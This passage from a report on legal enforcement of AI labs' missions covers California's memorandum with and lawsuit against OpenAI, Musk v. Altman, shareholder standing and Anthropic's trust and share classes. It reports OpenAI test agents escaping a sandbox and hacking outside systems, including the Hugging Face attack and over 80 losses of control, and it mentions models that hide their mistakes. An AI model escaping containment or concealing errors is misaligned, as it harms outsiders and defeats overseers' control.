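- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

A notice that omits material facts does not count, so OpenAI cannot start the three-week notice period with a vague one. The attorney general cannot veto a plan, but if he objects to it, he has those three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

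The list does not expressly cover the rule that, on safety matters, directors must consider only the mission. If OpenAI removed that rule from its certificate, it would be going back on paragraph 8, but Bonta might not find out until afterwards. The safety committee's powers have slightly better protection. The Foundation must tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The Foundation must also send him material amendments to the approval-right contract "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

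Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire outside experts and charge the Foundation for their reasonable costs. A change of control at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is hard to assess without bankers and specialist lawyers. However, the paragraph covers only transactions that need the 21 days' notice, so he cannot use it to charge the Foundation for engineers to test a model or find out how agents escaped from a sandbox.

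Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines and no deadline for fixing a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy, most likely an order that OpenAI keep its promises. Bonta also kept all his other rights. His decision not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and omitted nothing material. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the decision no longer binds him, but a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors have staked so much money on it.

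Paragraph 27 lets the two parties end the memorandum by written consent, and no clause requires them to tell the public first. A future attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could therefore agree to end it. Jennings's separate conditions in Delaware provide some protection against this.

### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about the attack and other security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued in the San Francisco court.

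The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its front page. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models under strict control. The second, the law on public nuisance, covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The alleged nuisance here is testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape.

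Neither law concerns charities, and the front page doesn't mention the Supervision Act or the memorandum. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes only those two claims. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for California, is not among the eight lawyers listed with Bonta.

Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group but did not name any director. He could still add individuals, because the complaint also lists "Does 1–100", the usual placeholder for people or companies that the state may add later. Florida's attorney general had already sued Altman personally in a separate case about ChatGPT's harm to users, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

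Bonta has not explained why he chose these two laws, but they make his case easier to prove. He can show that OpenAI misled the public by comparing its statements with its conduct, without having to prove what any director was thinking. The disadvantage for anyone interested in the mission is that the court could decide the whole case without considering whether the directors did their duty.

Still, his investigation has already led OpenAI to tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

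According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages that it had sent to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the related accusation that the company withheld details of the full range of incidents it knows about. If that is true, OpenAI may also have broken its promise in paragraph 18 to give Bonta's office timely information. Bonta could have asked the same court to enforce that promise.

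The state wants orders to make OpenAI test its models safely, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and the surrender of any profits from them. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. California courts have sometimes counted every person a company misled, and a million people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The Foundation would pay its half out of money meant for charity, and no director would pay any of the penalty.

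An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the directors. They would have to make sure the company obeyed, and a judge can punish people who knowingly help an organisation defy a court order.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs' agents have broken into outside systems, which is a reason to investigate those labs too, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's statements were misleading. As of late November, no court had ruled on either claim.

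### How to put a complaint before an attorney general

Anyone can complain to a state attorney general without a lawyer or standing to sue, but writing a complaint that a busy office can act on is difficult.

1. Decide which law the complaint is about. If the Foundation's directors seem to have put investors first, write to the officials who supervise charities in California and Delaware. If the company seems to have misled the public or run a dangerous test, write to the consumer protection lawyers. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information about OpenAI's security incidents to use its online report page.
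2. Quote the duty exactly, with the paragraph or section number.
3. Set out the facts in date order and attach the documents. Keep what you saw yourself apart from what you read and what you suspect.
4. Ask for something specific. "Obtain the safety committee's minutes for May to August 2026" is more useful than "investigate OpenAI".
5. Send it to both states. California has a form for complaints about charities, the CT-9, and a longer letter can go with it. Keep a dated copy.
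6. Look for allies, and publish the complaint if it contains nothing confidential. Write again if new evidence appears.

The April 2025 petition is a good model for the legal argument. The petitioners had to explain why California should supervise a Delaware nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the two groups that led the petition, and its partners argued that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, did most of its work there and had little contact with Delaware. They cited earlier California cases for each step.

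OpenAI's missing progress report would be a sensible subject for a first complaint to a state attorney general. The duty is one sentence long, anyone can check whether OpenAI has published the report, and the attorney general's office could start by asking for a publication date. A complaint that directors weighed investors' money in a safety decision would be far more serious, but someone without inside information would mostly be guessing.

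Employees should speak to a lawyer before sending company documents. SB 53's protections for staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general mainly cover those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

The office may then question the charity, negotiate, sue or do nothing. It does not have to explain its decision to the person who complained, and California's public records law exempts its investigation files from disclosure.

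### Suing as a relator

If the California attorney general's office is too busy to sue over a breach of a charitable trust, the attorney general can let a private person or group, called a relator, sue on the public's behalf. Section 5142 of the Corporations Code lists relators among those who can sue, along with the attorney general and the charity's directors and officers.

An applicant would normally send the attorney general's office a draft lawsuit with supporting evidence and show that it can pay for its own lawyers. If the attorney general agrees, the applicant becomes the "relator" and does most of the work, but the attorney general keeps the right to supervise the case.

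Relator status would give an outsider the standing to sue that members of the public lack. It would also let the outsider's lawyers demand documents and question directors under oath, as Musk's lawyers did in May 2026. But a relator would still have to prove a breach, and would not automatically see what OpenAI has told the state in confidence. OpenAI could also dispute whether section 5142 applies to a charity incorporated in Delaware.

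Relator status is most promising when the attorney general thinks a case is sound but lacks the staff or the will to run it. It does not help if the attorney general wants no one to bring the case, because he can refuse permission.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which the petitioners cited, California's Supreme Court let a minority of trustees sue to stop the majority from turning their osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. It did so partly because an attorney general may not hear about wrongdoing, and has too many other duties to sue except in serious cases. A director of the Foundation who lost a vote on the mission could try to rely on the same reasoning.

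### Limits of the office

Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware, and California has a lot of money at stake. Its AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum reflects this interest, since its introduction emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep its headquarters in the state.

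Bonta sued anyway. But an attorney general can win votes by suing an unpopular company as well as by protecting a large employer, and neither motive has much to do with whether directors kept to the mission.

Charity supervisors also have many other organisations to watch, with more than 100,000 registered charities in California alone. But states can share the work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

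The scheduled meetings with OpenAI are private. At least one quarterly meeting should have fallen between the restructuring and the agents' first escape in May 2026. Outsiders do not know whether Bonta's staff asked about test security at any of the meetings, or what OpenAI told them. His office could safely publish the meetings' dates and general topics, along with a short yearly statement on each commitment.

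Nobody can make an attorney general act. When Musk drew California Attorney General Bonta into his lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta asked to be dismissed from it, partly because the US Constitution protects states from most private suits in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta was investigating OpenAI's restructuring at the time, but if he had been indifferent to it, the public could have done little except vote against him.

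Charity law also gives attorneys general no power over Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet, because no charity controls them. Hedley and colleagues warned in their May letter that, unless there is criminal activity, an attorney general has no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit before purpose. The laws behind Bonta's November lawsuit, however, apply to every company. In September he said his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He could sue Anthropic if it deceived the public or its tests endangered people. He would probably have no case if its directors openly decided to give more weight to profit and less to safety, and nobody had yet been harmed.

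## Lawsuits by donors, shareholders and the public

A private plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, before a judge will consider what a director did. An attorney general automatically has standing to sue over a charity, but almost everyone else has to show a stake of their own.

| Plaintiff | Standing | What they must prove | What a win could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
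| Donor to the OpenAI Foundation | Probably, if the gift had a specific purpose | The purpose, a breach of it, and that they sued in time | Orders about the charity's assets, or money for it |
| Shareholders in a PBC, over the balance between profit and mission | Yes, above an ownership threshold | That directors were conflicted or uninformed, or made an indefensible decision | An order blocking or reopening the decision |
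| Shareholder, over failed oversight | Yes, on the company's behalf | That directors knowingly neglected to watch for a serious danger | Damages for the company, and often changes to the board |
| Person whom a product injured | Yes | The injury and its cause | Damages for that person |
| Anyone else | No, with narrow exceptions | – | – |

### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including the rent on its offices. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had used money meant for an open-source nonprofit to build a business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had helped them. In a filing shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) said that four of the 26 original claims were still set for trial against it: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The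 jury's verdict covered only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back.

Musk first tried to sue on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, and failed. California's law on self-dealing by a charity's directors lets only the charity, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone with relator status from the attorney general sue. Musk had left the board in 2018, and Shivon Zilis, his co-plaintiff on this claim, had left in 2023. Both had asked Attorney General Bonta for relator status, but he had not replied when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled against them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order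 Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who sues fellow directors and then loses the seat can continue the case, so the others cannot end it by voting the director out. A director who suspects colleagues of enriching themselves should therefore consider suing before resigning.

Musk had more success suing as a donor. OpenAI argued that a person who sets up a charitable trust cannot enforce it. That was the rule in the 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, but under the 2012 edition the person can enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers held that California follows the newer edition (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026). She also relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest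 surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university did not hire a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own a gift as soon as the donor pays it in. The judge answered that denying donors standing for this reason would significantly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. OpenAI then argued that section 5142, California's list of who may sue over a charitable trust, does not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. She rejected that argument because OpenAI has its headquarters and main activities in California and built up its assets there. A relator suing OpenAI would face this second objection and could cite her ruling, though California's courts need not follow a federal trial judge.

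It was less clear whether Musk had created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source, but his evidence was a series of emails, not a signed gift agreement. In March 2025 the judge called the question a "toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring in advance. Someone who gave OpenAI $100 without conditions would probably lose on this point. Donors who may want to enforce a mission later should put the purpose, and their right to sue over it, in writing before they give.

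### How Musk lost

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form for each claim, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. They also did not reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

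A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, starting when they discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so his trust claim failed if he knew or should have known of the wrong by August 5, 2021, and his enrichment claim failed if he knew or should have known by August 5, 2022. The American Bazaar gives a third cut-off of November 14, 2021, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case.

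There was plenty of evidence that Musk knew early. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". Altman sent him the draft terms of the for-profit company in 2018. In September 2020, eleven months before the first cut-off, Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change, and that he understood only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

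The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk promised to appeal, and she suggested that he would find it hard to win, according to Fortune (2026). He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending in the same case. The day after the verdict, he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. As of mid-August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which also reports that she had sent the whole dispute to a mediator. Musk's company xAI is pursuing an appeal against OpenAI, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

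The time limit is a serious problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because a charity seldom abandons its purpose all at once. A donor has little to complain about at the first small step, but by the time the pattern is obvious, the limit may have been running for years. Under the same three-year limit, a donor would have until about October 2028 to sue over the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI would surely argue that the change began much earlier. An attorney general has ten years to recover a charity's property.

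### What the lawsuit made public

Although Musk lost his case, outsiders learned a lot from discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Gonzalez Rogers's January ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, includes some of this evidence. In 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed to it, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He also asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The judge said that the notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive. Brockman also wrote in them that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

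Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in a 2018 email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. An OpenAI representative testified that after 2019 the nonprofit had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. A 2022 planning document listed removing the nonprofit "from formal control" among the aims of a restructuring, three years before the attorneys general had to decide whether to allow one.

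The list of Altman's outside investments and Kolter's account of the safety committee came out at the trial. Musk did not have to win for this information to become public, but he did have to survive OpenAI's early attempts to end the case, which depended on his having standing. The MPower investors had standing but lost before discovery.

### Shareholders and the 2% rule

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law restricts who can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit and mission. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

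When private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $19.3 billion, roughly the value of Daniela Amodei's whole stake at the offering price. Only a few holders, such as Amazon and Alphabet, could have met that minimum. Now that Anthropic is on Nasdaq, the minimum is $2 million, or about 0.0002% of $965 billion. At $83 a share that is 24,097 shares, so a thousand people could reach it together by buying 25 shares each, for $2,075 apiece. Buying extra would protect them against a fall in the share price, because at $75 their shares would be worth $1,875,000 and they could not sue. OpenAI Group is still private, so at its $852 billion valuation the minimum is about $17 billion, and it too would drop to $2 million on listing.

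Plaintiffs who sue on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the directors acted, so a group that buys shares after a reckless release cannot sue over that release in this way.

So far, nobody who met the threshold has won. In May 2025, the litigator Tyler Whitmer noted in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* that no reported case showed a shareholder successfully enforcing a PBC's mission, more than ten years after Delaware created the form. That still appears to be true. After the MPower ruling in July 2026, the law firm Weil called the case law on PBC directors' duties "scarce", although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly listed or about to be.

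The MPower case hardly tested the mission, because the investors were suing over the price. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, noticed that their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. Judge Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call a decision uninformed must show that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests they have to balance. The firm was concerned that a director might therefore avoid liability by proving that they had looked into just one. On that reading, a board that studied the sales forecast and ignored the testers' report would be safe. A later court may well reject that reading, since it would leave little of the duty to balance.

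Shareholders who suspect that the board ignored the mission should begin by demanding the company's records, which requires only one share and a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. They can get board minutes and the papers directors saw, though Delaware law has made it harder to get emails since 2025. The minutes may be of little help, because Gibson Dunn and *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) both advise boards to record that they considered each interest. The minutes may therefore mention the public benefit even if the directors barely discussed it.

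Every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. At a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, one of them will presumably pass it to a journalist. Section 367 restricts only suits over how directors balance competing interests, so the owner of a single share could probably sue if the company never sent the statement.

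A shareholder who won a balancing case could expect a court order that blocks a deal or makes the directors decide again. Any damages would normally go to the company, and most charters exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. An investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock could also sue for the opposite reason, arguing that the directors gave the mission too much weight when they withheld Claude Mythos. Most people with that much stock bought it to make money, so the lower threshold may lead to more suits challenging caution than seeking it, though section 365(b) would protect the directors in either case.

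### Directors who fail to keep watch

Directors can also be liable for dangers they never looked into. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors can fail in this duty by having no such system or by consciously ignoring the one they have, for example by disregarding clear warnings. In either case the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they were careless. Judges dismiss most of these claims early.

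Two claims that got further were about safety. Blue Bell ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report problems to it. A suit by Boeing's shareholders was also allowed to go ahead in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience.

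In 2022, however, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim by SolarWinds shareholders who blamed the board for weak oversight of security. Hackers had used the company's software to get into US government agencies. The plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any law, and the court did not think poor reporting to the board amounted to bad faith.

Safety is at least as central to an AI lab as clean machinery is to an ice cream maker. Until recently, though, labs were more like SolarWinds, because few laws governed how they tested their models. SB 53 now makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Directors who knowingly let their company do this would be allowing it to break the law, which is the kind of conduct *Caremark* covers.

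The Hugging Face attack shows how hard such a claim would still be. OpenAI has a safety committee that receives reports, so a shareholder could not easily argue that it had no oversight system, though they might argue that the system did not cover internal tests. To show that directors ignored a warning, the shareholder would need evidence that the directors knew about the agents' escape in May and did nothing. If nobody told the directors, that made the attack more likely, but it would help their defense in court.

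An oversight claim rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty, so section 367's threshold probably doesn't apply to it. Directors might answer that deciding how closely to monitor safety is a balancing decision, in which case the threshold and the protection of section 365(b) would both apply. The plaintiff's best reply is that directors who never considered the question made no decision that the law could protect. Delaware's courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

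Even a successful claim would compensate the company only for its own losses. If a model did great harm to strangers and cost the lab nothing, a shareholder would have little to recover.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

Hardly anyone can enforce OpenAI's mission, because it is meant to benefit everyone. Judges worry that if every possible beneficiary of a charity could sue, charities would spend their donations on lawyers. In *Holt*, California's Supreme Court let trustees of an osteopathic college sue, stressing that trustees, unlike the general public, are few and already responsible for the charity.

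The main exception is for people with a special interest, usually members of a small, well-defined group that the charity exists to serve. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), an appeals court in Washington, D.C. let elderly widows challenge a charity's plan to close its home for poor widows from one part of the city. People whom the OpenAI Foundation had promised a particular grant might qualify too. Fear of losing control of AI would probably not be enough, because everyone has the same interest in avoiding that. Section 5142 also lets people sue if they have a contractual or property interest in a charity's assets, which few members of the public have.

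People whom a product has injured can sue for their own losses. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) mentions dozens of pending lawsuits against the company, including one over a death. These cases can cost a lab money and uncover documents, but the plaintiffs need not mention the mission. They also come only after harm has occurred, so if a board takes a terrible risk and no harm results, nobody has an injury to sue over.

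### Proposals to widen standing

Reformers could start without a new law. A nonprofit watchdog could buy $2.5 million of Anthropic stock and hold it permanently, which would satisfy both the minimum stake for suing and the rule that a plaintiff must have owned shares when the directors acted. The watchdog would have a legal stake in how the board balances profit against the public benefit, but little reason to care about dividends. At OpenAI, the company and California's attorney general could amend their memorandum to let a named outside body enforce it.

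Many states' benefit corporation laws follow a model statute that lets a company use its founding documents to give people other than directors and large shareholders the right to sue over its mission. Delaware could copy that provision, though a lab would still have to choose to use it.

California's legislature could also improve the relator procedure by requiring the attorney general to decide on applications within 90 days and give reasons. Musk and Zilis waited months for an answer from Bonta's office. The attorney general would remain in charge but would find it harder to block a case by ignoring it.

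The broadest proposal is a citizen suit, like those in American environmental law. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a lab that breaks its safety framework. A citizen-suit law could let outsiders sue too. Federal courts would require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, so the law would work better in state courts.

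California's history supports the fear of nuisance suits. Its Unfair Competition Law once let anybody sue on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to demand settlements from thousands of small businesses over trivial violations. In 2004 voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. Rivals may also abuse wider standing. Musk runs a competing lab, and while his suit was pending he led a $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California remarked that this undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Yet much of what the public knows about OpenAI's directors came from that suit. A law could exclude competitors, require a judge's permission before a case goes ahead, and allow court orders but no damages, which would remove most of the profit from a bad claim.

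Directors might also become too cautious. They could delay a useful medical model because a lawyer was nervous, or refuse to serve at all. Largely for this reason, Delaware has since 1986 let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness. Limiting plaintiffs to court orders instead of damages would also protect directors' savings, but a frightened board could still commission unnecessary reports, which could take engineers away from testing.

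The objection about technical judgement is the hardest to answer. Judges already use expert witnesses to decide cases about surgery and aircraft design, but those fields have settled standards. Specialists disagree about how to tell whether an advanced model is safe. A judge could not sensibly rule that a model which sometimes conceals its mistakes needs three more months of testing. But the judge could check the minutes to see whether the directors had the testers' report before they voted and, if not, order them to read it and vote again.

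## Giving a separate body the power to appoint and remove directors

People with the power to replace directors can act without suing or proving that the board was conflicted or uninformed. If the board votes to release a model that hides its mistakes, they can ask why and replace directors whose answers don't convince them. Much of the effect comes before any dismissal, because directors who want to keep their seats will consider how these people might react when they vote.

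At most companies, shareholders have the power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI has given this power to the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic has given it to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both groups can override investors for the sake of the mission.

The threat of dismissal has limits, because dismissal comes after the directors have voted and cannot recall a released model. Choosing good directors at the start probably matters more than threatening to remove bad ones, but much then depends on who chooses the members of the appointing body.

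### The trust and its single share

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Sitting trustees choose new trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two trustees are Ben Bernanke and Chris Stubbs.

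The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, though a former trustee, Paul Christiano, did. He was a trustee in December 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

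The trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The share pays nothing and has no expiry date, and the trustees cannot sell it. At first the trust could elect one director out of five. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, according to an article by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

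Anthropic now has five classes of share, and only holders of Class A and Class N have a claim on its profits.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
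| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the trust's directors |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A stock does not dilute the Class F share.

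The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares. According to Lichtenberg, the charitable fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they could give away nearly all of it and still keep the Class F votes.

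Anthropic's explanation, in a draft of the filing that The Straits Times described, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is some evidence of shared conviction. But if four of them changed their minds about the mission, no outside shareholder could outvote them.

Business partners can have influence beyond their voting shares, because a company that depends on a lender's next payment will listen to that lender even if it has no votes. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026) reported that partners were expected to put about $26 billion into non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and was still offering another $10 billion of financing, subject to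 conditions. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, also supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it.

### The seventh seat

Under the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains why that qualification matters. The trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders, in practice the founders with their 50.1%, choose three more. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

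Suppose a seven-member board is deciding whether to release a model that hides its mistakes. The trust's three directors vote to hold it back, but the three elected by the founders and the seventh director vote to release it. The trustees can't change the result by replacing their own directors, who already voted against release. They could replace the seventh director only with permission from a committee that probably agrees with that director.

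An empty seventh seat would not help them much either. The board would split three to three, and a tied motion normally fails. A tie would stop a release if releases needed the board's approval. But if managers could release models without it, a tied board could not order them to wait or dismiss the chief executive.

The trust's majority therefore depends on one person whom neither side can replace alone. This could make the seventh director the most independent member of the board, but it could also favour candidates who have never said anything that would worry either side.

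Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would elect three of five directors (60%). It still elects three by itself, but the board now has seven (43%). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors will have to make the effort to remove them, "and they may not be able to remove a majority."

### Who can enforce the trust, and who can end it

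Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee, so its founding agreement has to name someone else who can. In 2023, Anthropic said that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a sufficient percentage of the shares for a sufficient time, but it did not specify the percentage or the time. None of these parties represents the public, so if the trustees neglected the mission, only the company they are supposed to watch and the investors they are supposed to resist could sue them.

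The outside lawyers' article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance listed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

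The size of that supermajority is hard to establish. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, wrote in May that the full details were not public. A machine-compiled wiki gives 75% of the voting stock as one of two routes available before November 2025, but this evidence is weak and out of date. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the certificate in force before the listing, reports that changing the certificate's rules on the trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so the trust's three could block a change if the rule survived the listing. The rule covered the certificate but may not have covered the separate trust agreement, which contained several of the important terms.

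The listing seems to have changed who controls the failsafe. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Voting on this is one of the few purposes of the Class E shares, which employees hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors have lost influence by comparison. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. They would have at most 49.9% of general votes, so they could not reach any supermajority counted on those votes without the founders.

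It now looks unlikely that Amazon and Google could together end Anthropic's trust, as some readers feared when it was announced, because their Class N shares do not vote on general matters. A more realistic danger is that the trust makes a decision that founders and staff both dislike, such as a long pause that loses the company its lead. Employees who pledge stock to charity still have a reason to want a high share price.

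### OpenAI's appointment rules

The OpenAI Foundation also holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, called Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. (Anthropic's shares of the same name carry no general vote.) The Foundation can appoint or remove any of the nine directors without a committee's consent.

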